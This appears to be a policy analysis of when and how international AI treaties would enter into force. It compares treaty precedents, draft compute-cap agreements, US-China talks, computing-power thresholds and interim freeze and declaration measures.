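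It is harder to show that the commission caused this loyalty, because governments also fund the commission when they already support the treaty. Their loyalty has also not been enough to bring the treaty into force. None of the 44 states that must ratify it has newly done so since 2012, even though the network kept growing. Koplow warned in 2017 that support for the interim arrangements might not last indefinitely, and the unpaid dues and frozen budget make his warning somewhat more credible.

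### Does it remove the reason to ratify?

Critics can fairly say that a CTBT signatory gets the monitoring data, a vote and jobs for its citizens while remaining free to ratify later or never. It must pay dues and observe the interim obligation, but it doesn't have to accept inspections.

Still, this does little to explain the nine missing ratifications. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, so they have turned down the benefits of membership as well as the duties. A working monitoring network also partly answers the US Senate's doubts about detecting small secret tests. Membership of the commission did not stop ten more of the 44 states from ratifying after 1999.

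The chemical weapons case suggests that interim benefits do little to discourage ratification when they are due to expire. Signatories could attend meetings and vote for four years, but many still hurried to ratify before April 1997, when council seats and inspector posts became open only to parties. CTBT signatories have no comparable date by which they must ratify or lose their interim benefits.

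The seabed case is more mixed. Six countries had registered claims, either directly or through a national company or agency. None of them had ratified the convention when it entered into force in November 1994, but all six had by March 1997. They could not get approval to mine without joining, which gave them a reason to ratify eventually, but the 1994 rewrite of the mining rules probably mattered more.

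## When would existing and proposed AI agreements take effect?

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature on 5 September 2024 but is still not in force as of December 2026. The Council of Europe (2026) describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

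### Five ratifications

The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's member states. According to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* on Kris Yotam's wiki, it then takes effect on the first day of the month after three more months have passed, so the wait is between three and four months.

According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, ten governments and organisations signed the convention on the first day, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025, and Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026. As of 23 October 2026, the database listed only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. Even if four more signatories had ratified the next day, the convention could not have entered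 into force before 1 February 2027.

The EU's ratification counts as one of the five required, but not as one of the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. All 27 EU countries are members, but none has signed the convention separately, so those three will probably come from the 15 non-EU members that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

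The Council of Europe's AI convention can enter into force without ratification by any leading AI state. The United States has signed but not ratified it, and China has not signed it. Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay could bring it into force by ratifying it alongside the EU. The absence of leading states would do less harm here than it did to the Moon Agreement, because the convention mainly concerns how each party protects people under its own authority. Norway, for example, can stop its officials from using a discriminatory algorithm whatever China does.

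The convention needs few ratifications to enter into force, but they have been slow to come. At the signing in 2024, the Council's secretary general hoped that ratifications would follow quickly, Eunews reported. Twenty-seven months later, the convention has one. The Convention on Cluster Munitions needed 30 ratifications and entered into force within 20 months of its signing.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article, reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", a treaty that is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal. In his account, a government improves its reputation by signing and doesn't yet have to change its laws, while ratification takes parliamentary time and legal review. Entry into force would also start regular conferences of the parties, which could not punish anyone but would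 interpret the convention and monitor how governments carry it out.

The EU's ratification fits this explanation, because the EU probably had the least left to do. It already had its AI Act, which it declared it would use to apply the convention to private companies. Its parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Other parties may deal with companies differently. Norway promised to apply the convention's main chapters to them, while Ukraine promised only "other appropriate measures".

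### Drafts that would limit AI development

Researchers outside government have drafted much stricter treaties, which would limit the computing power anyone may use to train AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early example. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, produced two more in 2025. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at every mental task, because it believes this could cause human extinction. Its first draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025), accompanies a book. Its second is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

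All three would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the individual calculations that computer chips perform. They differ in how the ban would start.

| Draft | What it provides | Could it start without the United States and China? |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 60 days after any two states ratify | Yes |
| MIRI's first draft | No entry-into-force clause | Only if they took no part in negotiating it |
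| Scher and colleagues | A governing council of the United States and China | Not in practice |

Under Miotti's clause, any two states, such as Fiji and Nepal, could bring the ban into force. If the United States then ratified, the treaty would bind it thirty days later, whether or not China had joined. The two powers could avoid one being bound without the other by depositing their instruments on the same day, as they did for the Paris Agreement, but the clause would not require this. Miotti drew on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which required 43 and 65 ratifications to enter into force.

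The ban would also start before anyone could properly check compliance. The parties would have to report where they keep large numbers of advanced chips, but they would begin negotiating about outside investigators and an enforcement agency only once the treaty was in force. Until those talks succeeded, each party would depend on the others' reports and on its own intelligence services.

A state that was bound while its rival was not could withdraw on six months' notice, on much the same terms as in the CTBT. Six months may be too long for AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, and recommends a four-month notice period so that parties can respond before an outsider overtakes them.

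MIRI's first draft has fifteen articles, none of which covers entry into force. If states adopted it unchanged, the default rule in Article 24 of the Vienna Convention would apply, and every negotiating state would have to ratify before it took effect. The draft says its writers are not well versed in international law and expect experts to revise the text, so they probably didn't intend this result. The draft reserves five of the fifteen seats on its council for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, but it doesn't otherwise require them to join.

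The missing date matters because several duties depend on it. Within 120 days of entry into force, each party would have to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would have to register these clusters and move them to declared sites. The treaty would also create the international agency that monitors these moves, leaving it almost no time to hire and train inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention's preparatory commission had four years to do this.

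The draft would also give developers a reason to hurry, because a company could train an enormous model just before entry into force, when the cap would not yet apply. Afterwards, the draft would limit any further training of that model to 10²³ operations but would not require the company to delete it. France and China similarly hurried to complete their last nuclear tests before the CTBT.

Scher and colleagues replace the fifteen-member council with one that starts with only the United States and China and could add members later. Both states would have to agree before the council could appoint a director-general, adopt a budget or approve a surprise inspection, and either could veto the decisions of the council's technical staff. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve, in writing and on site, every training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in any member country.

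The agreement could not function until both states had joined, whatever its entry-into-force clause. Scher and colleagues agree that no AI agreement would be viable without both. But requiring both to ratify would give each a veto only until the agreement entered into force, whereas seats on this council would give each a lasting one. For example, if the director-general lowered the training cap in an emergency, the change would lapse after thirty days unless both approved it. Other powers might hesitate to join on those terms.

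Scher and colleagues have a fairly good argument for starting with just the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, but if both countries stopped, a third would probably take a couple of years to catch up. If these rough estimates from 2025 are about right, the United States has strong reason to insist that China participate from the start but can let other countries join later. Scher and colleagues expect most of them to follow because of American and Chinese influence, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions.

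They also admit that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. They propose building up to it in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and ending with the full limits. The arrangement would then not take effect on a single date. Governments could begin exchanging information long before they were ready to ratify a cap on training.

However, the delay would weaken the cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, if states agreed on a cap of 10²⁴ operations and it took 52 months to enter into force, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did, the cap would by then allow a system as capable as one that would have needed more than 10²⁶ operations at signing. The estimate comes from past language models and may not hold. The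 technical staff could also propose a lower cap, but only once the agreement had created their organisation.

**A joint laboratory.** The *Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation*, a 2023 blueprint by Tolga Bilge, would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop models above 10²³ operations, and nobody could go above 2.5 × 10²⁵, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). If these rules took effect before the laboratory opened, nobody could lawfully develop models between those two limits. The laboratory would therefore need to be ready when the rules took effect, or the treaty would need a transition period.

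### In force but not yet active

A treaty can be in force even though its main duties don't apply until a later event, which we can call activation. The mining duty in the Moon Agreement is one example.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty that would work in a similar way. Once enough states had ratified the treaty, it would bind them, but its restrictions on developers would take effect in two steps. Developers could work freely below a set amount of computing power, but one that crossed the threshold would have to submit to audits of its model, information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable.

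How soon such a treaty's oversight rules would apply in practice depends on the threshold it sets. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. With a threshold of 10²⁴ or lower, the rules would apply to new models the size of DeepSeek-R1 from the day the treaty entered into force, and the threshold would do little more than exempt small developers.

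Governments could instead wait for a dangerous ability to appear, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. This would track the danger more closely, but such an ability is much harder to establish. A model that answers biology questions well can't necessarily help anyone build a weapon. Scholefield and colleagues report that rewording a test can greatly change a model's score, and that the UK's AI Security Institute does not think current tests can certify a system as safe. They cite the researcher Righetti's suggestion that experts design tests whose results would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help.

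Scher and colleagues object to waiting at all. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, and that once one exists, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. This is a strong objection to a trigger that depends on harm already being possible, but a weaker one to a low computing threshold, which could apply well before that point.

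A government that doubts the danger would find a conditional treaty easier to ratify, since it would expect the burdensome duties never to apply. But governments would dispute the danger again when deciding whether to activate those duties. The state with the most advanced AI would then have the most to lose by admitting that it had reached the threshold, and if activation required its agreement, it would again have a veto. Computing power is a crude measure of risk, but using it as the threshold would leave less room for dispute.

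States would face a similar question when they wanted to relax the limits. Finke looked at arms and environmental treaties and found none that set specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. He suggests a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely resuming development.

### Talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026 (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Later that month, at a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, they agreed to hold regular talks on AI. The White House said that this "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

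Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, described the dialogue's aims shortly before he left for another Trump–Xi meeting, in Shenzhen that month. The two sides would try to prevent misunderstandings and set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. None of these aims would limit what either country may build. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he warned that neither country should have illusions about their differences on AI.

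Political undertakings like these don't need to be ratified or enter into force, so they can start as soon as both governments are ready. That suits a warning channel, because each side wants to hear about the other's accidents and neither loses much if the other stops calling. Miotti's draft would require its parties to set up an international hotline, but the United States and China could set one up without a treaty. Their dialogue also resembles the first stage that Scher and colleagues propose.

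However, it gives neither side any legal assurance. Neither government has signed a treaty, so either could stop sharing its testing methods at any time without breaking one, and the interim obligation in Article 18 would not apply. This matters little for a telephone line, but it would matter far more to a government deciding whether to halt its largest training runs in return for a rival's promise to do the same.

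## Which entry-into-force rules would suit an AI agreement?

A government that agreed to halt its largest training runs would want its rival to stop on the same day, and the treaty's entry-into-force clause would determine whether that happened. The table compares five entry-into-force rules for a hypothetical treaty that caps the computing power anyone may use in one training run and requires each party to declare its large data centres. The assessments in the table are inferences from how similar rules have worked elsewhere.

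| Who must ratify | Who could block it | Whom it could bind while a rival stays free | How soon it could start | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | Either of them | Neither of them | Two months to never | Well, unless a third state catches up first |
| Those two and any 20 others | Either of them, or many of the others together | Neither of them | Later, if the 20 are slow | Much the same |
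| States with 55% of AI computing power | The United States | The United States | Once the United States ratifies | Badly, because capacity grows so fast |
| The United States, China, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, with a waiver after a year | Either of the first two, and the other three for a year | Neither of the first two | Within a year of signature, if the first two are ready | Fairly well, unless new chip-makers emerge |
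| Any ten states | No single state | Every member | Months to years | It can grow, but may never include the leaders |

### Requiring the United States and China

The simplest rule would bring the treaty into force once the United States and China had both ratified it, and let other states accede. Neither country would then be bound before the other. American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, according to an estimate Finke cites, so a cap that bound only the United States could erase that lead within a year.

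At best, the two governments could deposit their instruments of ratification on the same day, as the three test ban powers did in October 1963, two months after their treaty opened for signature. But even a two-party treaty can stall. START II needed only two ratifications and never entered into force. If the agreement could not enter into force without US ratification, the Senate would not face a deadline like the one it faced over the Chemical Weapons Convention.

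These two names will probably remain the right ones for some years. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written to support a scenario about Europe's future in AI, counts almost 24 gigawatts of very large data-centre projects announced in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. It forecasts a world total of about 370 gigawatts by 2031, so even if companies build all of these projects, they would give each of the six countries at most about 2% of that total.

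Drafters could also require a number of other states to join, say any 20. More members would bring money, inspectors and political support, but waiting for them could delay the start. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which needed forty states besides its three named powers, took a year longer to enter into force than the Outer Space Treaty, which needed two. A plain count also wouldn't ensure that the states hosting large data centres joined. Twenty states with no large data centres could satisfy it while Malaysia and the Emirates stayed out. If a third country would need a couple of years to catch up, as Scher and colleagues estimate, the two powers would lose far more by waiting for the 20 than by starting without them.

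### Counting computing power

An AI treaty could enter into force once states holding a set share of the world's AI computing power have ratified it. With today's shares, this rule would protect China from being bound without the United States but expose the United States to being bound without China, even though it seems a natural fit for a treaty that regulates computing power.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that the United States hosted about 75% of AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 and China about 15%. Using customs records, the research institute Epoch AI estimated in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 was in the United States by October 2026 and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counted chips by owner and found that five American companies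 owned over 70% at the end of 2025 and all Chinese companies together just over 5%.

*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) reports a very different result from a Chinese state research academy, which found that China has about 39% of the world's "intelligent computing" capacity and the United States 31%. The table applies the blocking rule, under which a state can stop a treaty alone if the other states together fall short of the threshold.

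| Estimate | United States | China | The United States alone meets a threshold up to | China alone blocks a threshold above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputers by location, March 2025 | 75% | 15% | 75% | 85% |
| AI chips by location, October 2026 | 72% | 10% | 72% | 90% |
| AI chips by owner, end of 2025 | Over 70% | Just over 5% | About 70% | About 95% |
| Chinese academy's figures | 31% | 39% | 31% | 61% |

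On any of Epoch AI's figures, the United States could meet a 55% threshold by itself. If the treaty also required 55 states, as the Paris Agreement did, the United States and 54 small countries could bring it into force. The cap would then bind the leading AI power but not its nearest rival. On the academy's figures, neither power could meet a 55% threshold alone or block the treaty by staying out.

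Based on the October 2026 shares, a threshold high enough to require China's ratification would have to exceed 90%, which would let other countries block the treaty too. At 91%, the United States and China would supply 82 percentage points, and the other countries, which have only 18, would have to supply 9. Any group of those countries with slightly more than half of their combined computing power could then block the treaty. If China's true share turned out to be 8% instead of 10%, the treaty could enter into force without it. Drafters who want China in from the start would do much better to name it as a required party.

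Nobody knows China's share of the world's AI computing power well enough to base a treaty on it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the question as unanswered. The Chinese government reported 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second) at the end of 2025 and ranked the country second in the world, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the academy's 39%. If the government's figure counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Google's holding of about 5 million H100-equivalents was roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. China's share would then be about 8%.

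A country's share also depends on the unit of measurement. Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work, so Europe 2031 puts China's share at about 5% in H100-equivalents and 11.5% in gigawatts. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, measured the electrical capacity of AI data centres and estimated that 67% of it was in the United States in 2024. They identified the data centres partly from public records, so they may have underestimated capacity in countries that publish less.

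Counting by location suits a treaty with inspections, because only the host state can admit inspectors. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that American companies often build abroad, and Chinese companies rent computing power outside China, which Epoch AI says American export rules generally permit. Counting by owner would credit a Google data centre in Finland to the United States, although Finland would have to inspect it. It would also credit rented chips to the owner's country rather than the user's, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. Neither method measures the largest training runs directly, since Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading laboratories.

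A table of countries' shares would go out of date quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If that continues and owners keep their old chips running, the chips counted at signature would provide 40% of the world's AI computing power a year later and 16% after two years. After 52 months, the time the Chemical Weapons Convention took to enter into force, they would provide about 2%. Countries' shares may change less. Europe 2031 projects that the United States will have a little under 70% in 2031 and China about 15%, though it also projects that growth will slow well before then.

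### Chip-making states, and Taiwan

New chips soon outnumber old ones, so a cap will not hold for long unless the states that make chips, chipmaking machines and memory also join. Drafters might require Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea to ratify alongside the United States and China. If each of the five had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all would ratify would be 77%, compared with 90% if only the United States and China were required.

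A waiver with a deadline could recover most of that difference. The clause might let the United States and China bring the treaty into force together if any of the other three had not ratified within a year of signature. It should still require both of them to ratify. They would have to waive jointly, because a separate waiver for each state, as in the Treaty of Tlatelolco, could leave one rival bound alone.

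By refusing to join, the chip-making states could delay the treaty for only a year, which is long enough to ask for compensation for lost sales. The Hamburg experiment suggests that a fallback also slightly weakens the incentive to join at the first attempt. A harder problem is balance, because all three additional states are American allies and China may see the longer list as an attempt to give them control of its chip supply.

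The list also omits Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. China claims Taiwan as a province, and most governments do not recognise it as a state. China would almost certainly refuse to join a treaty that Taiwan could ratify. Scher and colleagues suggest using nuclear inspections as a model. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it follows the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

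An AI treaty could use a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip plants. But making that arrangement a condition for entry into force would give Taiwan's government a veto over a treaty it could not join, and China and the United States another way to delay. It would be safer to have the treaty's preparatory commission negotiate the arrangement while governments are ratifying.

### Should a willing coalition start first?

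If an AI treaty took effect once any ten states had joined, no single government could block it. This rule would not guarantee quick entry into force, as the Council of Europe's AI convention shows. The treaty could also take effect without the United States and China, in which case its members could host at most about 18% of the world's AI computing power.

There is still a good case for starting with a small group. It could write declaration forms, train inspectors and find out which methods work, so that a tested system would be ready if the leading powers became more worried about AI. Its members could require American companies to declare the data centres they run on members' territory, even if Washington opposed the treaty. They could also put some pressure on non-members by reserving council seats and inspector posts for parties, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Waiting for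 both leading powers means having no treaty if either refuses, and states can withdraw their ratifications during a long wait, as happened with the CTBT.

The case for waiting is strongest for the cap itself. Ten states without a leading AI company would give up little by accepting it and would barely reduce the danger. They might also lose investment as companies moved their data centres to countries outside the treaty. If the United States joined such a coalition without China, it would give up its lead and get no Chinese restraint in return. A cautious American government could sensibly refuse, and a treaty that it expected to bind the United States but not China might also make it less willing to consider later proposals.

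These arguments apply to different duties, so a treaty could use two entry rules. Its declarations and inspection body could start after any ten ratifications, and its cap only after both the United States and China had ratified. A state that joined early would take on paperwork and dues but would not have to stop a training run before the two leaders did. The main drawback is that the two powers might accept the declarations and never ratify the cap. Even then, other governments would have more information than they would under a single entry rule that neither power ever satisfied.

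### What a long wait would cost

Researchers often measure AI progress by task horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) both estimate that task horizon doubles about every four months. The table shows how much task horizon would grow at that pace during the waiting times of four earlier treaties, and how much the world's stock of AI computing power would grow at 2.5-fold a year.

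| A wait as long as that of | Months | Doublings of task horizon | Task horizon grows | Computing power grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Limited Test Ban Treaty | 2 | Half of one | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold |
| The Outer Space Treaty | 8 | 2 | 4-fold | 1.8-fold |
| The Non-Proliferation Treaty | 20 | 5 | 32-fold | 4.6-fold |
| The Chemical Weapons Convention | 52 | 13 | About 8,000-fold | 53-fold |

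The last row is an extrapolation, not a forecast. After 13 doublings, a system that could do a day's work when the agreement was signed would be able to do a task that takes one person about 33 years, and nobody has a test for tasks that long. If the doubling time were seven months, a 52-month wait would span about 7.4 doublings, or a roughly 170-fold increase. Task horizons also don't measure danger, since a system that can work alone for ten times as long isn't necessarily ten times as likely to cause a disaster.

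We also can't tell from the arithmetic which rule would produce a short wait. The Limited Test Ban Treaty entered into force two months after it was signed, but the talks leading to it took eight years, which would span 24 doublings at the same pace.

A threshold fixed at signature could be badly out of date by the time the treaty starts. Scholefield and colleagues report that most proposals would revise their thresholds periodically. Miotti's draft provides for a meeting at least once a year, and Heim and Koessler suggest revisions as often as every couple of months. If the revision clause took effect only on entry into force, a treaty meant to be revised every two months would miss about 26 revisions during a 52-month wait. Signatories should therefore apply that clause provisionally, so that the treaty starts with a current threshold.

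### An interim package

Besides updating the numbers, signatories could adopt the measures in the next table. No treaty has combined them for AI, but each has at least a partial precedent in arms control.

| Measure | What signatories would do | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Permit no training run larger than a level set by reference to a past date | After six months, unless both the United States and China renew it |
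| Declarations | List data centres above 10 megawatts within 45 days, with their location, capacity, owner and main users | At entry into force, or after three years |
| Verification commission | Train inspectors, test ways of checking how chips are used, and propose new thresholds | When the permanent organisation takes over, with votes only for ratifying states after three years |

Signatories could create the commission at once through a separate resolution, as the CTBT's signatories did. The declarations resemble the site diagrams that the United States and Russia exchanged under New START before it entered into force. Letting signatories vote for only three years unless they ratify would give them a reason to do so, which the CTBT's commission has never provided.

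The freeze would bind signatories under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, but only from the day both leading powers had confirmed that they could apply it. The interim obligation in Article 18 would be much weaker, because it might not forbid a single very large training run.

The level of the freeze determines which data centres matter. An H100 is rated at 990 trillion operations a second, and a 10-megawatt data centre could run about 7,000 of them. At half their rated speed, they would take just over three days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the cap in the MIRI drafts. To check a cap that low, inspectors would have to find very small clusters, so Scher and colleagues want declarations from 16 H100s upward. At the same speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to complete that run.

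With a freeze at 10²⁷ operations, the 10-megawatt site would need about nine years. Declarations of large data centres could therefore support a freeze near the top of the range long before anyone could check a strict cap. (A developer could still split one run across many undeclared sites, so the declarations would not settle the matter.)

AI companies would have a reason to start large training runs before an agreement is signed. They would not need new data centers, because much of the world's AI computing power is used for other purposes, and a company with enough money could rent some of it for a few months.

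If the freeze were set at the size of the largest training run completed before talks began, a later run could not raise the permitted level. The company would still have the larger model and what it learned from training it. The package could require signatories to declare any larger model trained since talks began and to keep it out of public use until the treaty was in force. But a state that kept such a model for its own use would still gain from rushing to train it, so short negotiations would help more than any clause.

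**Constitutional limits.** The freeze would probably fail this test in the United States, at least at first, because private companies own nearly all the chips and the president would probably need legislation to impose it. Passing an ordinary statute does not require a two-thirds vote, but it could take as long as ratification. Company promises might serve in the meantime, although a company could withdraw its promise without putting the United States in breach.

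Each signatory could instead list the measures it can't yet apply, as the United Kingdom's trade agreement with Colombia, Ecuador and Peru allows. If the United States listed the freeze, China would not have to observe it either. The commission could still start work on signature, and voluntary declarations would be practical because a few companies could supply most of the American data. A freeze from the day of signature is therefore the least realistic part of the package, unless the president gets the legislation before signing.

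Distrust is a risk during the interim period because nobody would have a right to inspect. Each power would compare the other's declarations with its own intelligence. Even the declaring government may not know some relevant facts, such as how many smuggled chips are in its country. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. A single network of 660,000 H100s could perform 10²⁷ operations in about five weeks.

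Requiring both the host state and the owner's home state to report each data centre would make declarations harder to falsify, because the commission could look for mismatches. In trade statistics, for example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. Double reporting would not catch a data centre that a government built secretly at home with its own chips.

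The expiry date limits what either side could lose to cheating. If China trained in secret throughout a six-month freeze, it could close the gap with the United States by about six months, and Washington could then refuse to renew the freeze. China risks preserving the American lead by agreeing to a freeze, so it would probably agree only if it expected to fall further behind without the freeze.

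Finke warns that developers might use the time before a fixed limit expires to prepare for faster development, and that companies could concentrate their lobbying on the renewal decision. At the present rate, the world's AI computing power would grow about 1.6-fold during a six-month freeze and more than sixfold during a two-year one, so a longer freeze could end in a much larger jump. Six-month terms reduce that risk but give opponents a new chance to end the freeze at each renewal.

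The draft by Scher and colleagues would make leaving much harder. A state that withdrew from the full agreement would have to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable all its large chip clusters. Such a term might keep states in a finished treaty, but in an interim package it would give a hesitant government a strong reason not to sign.
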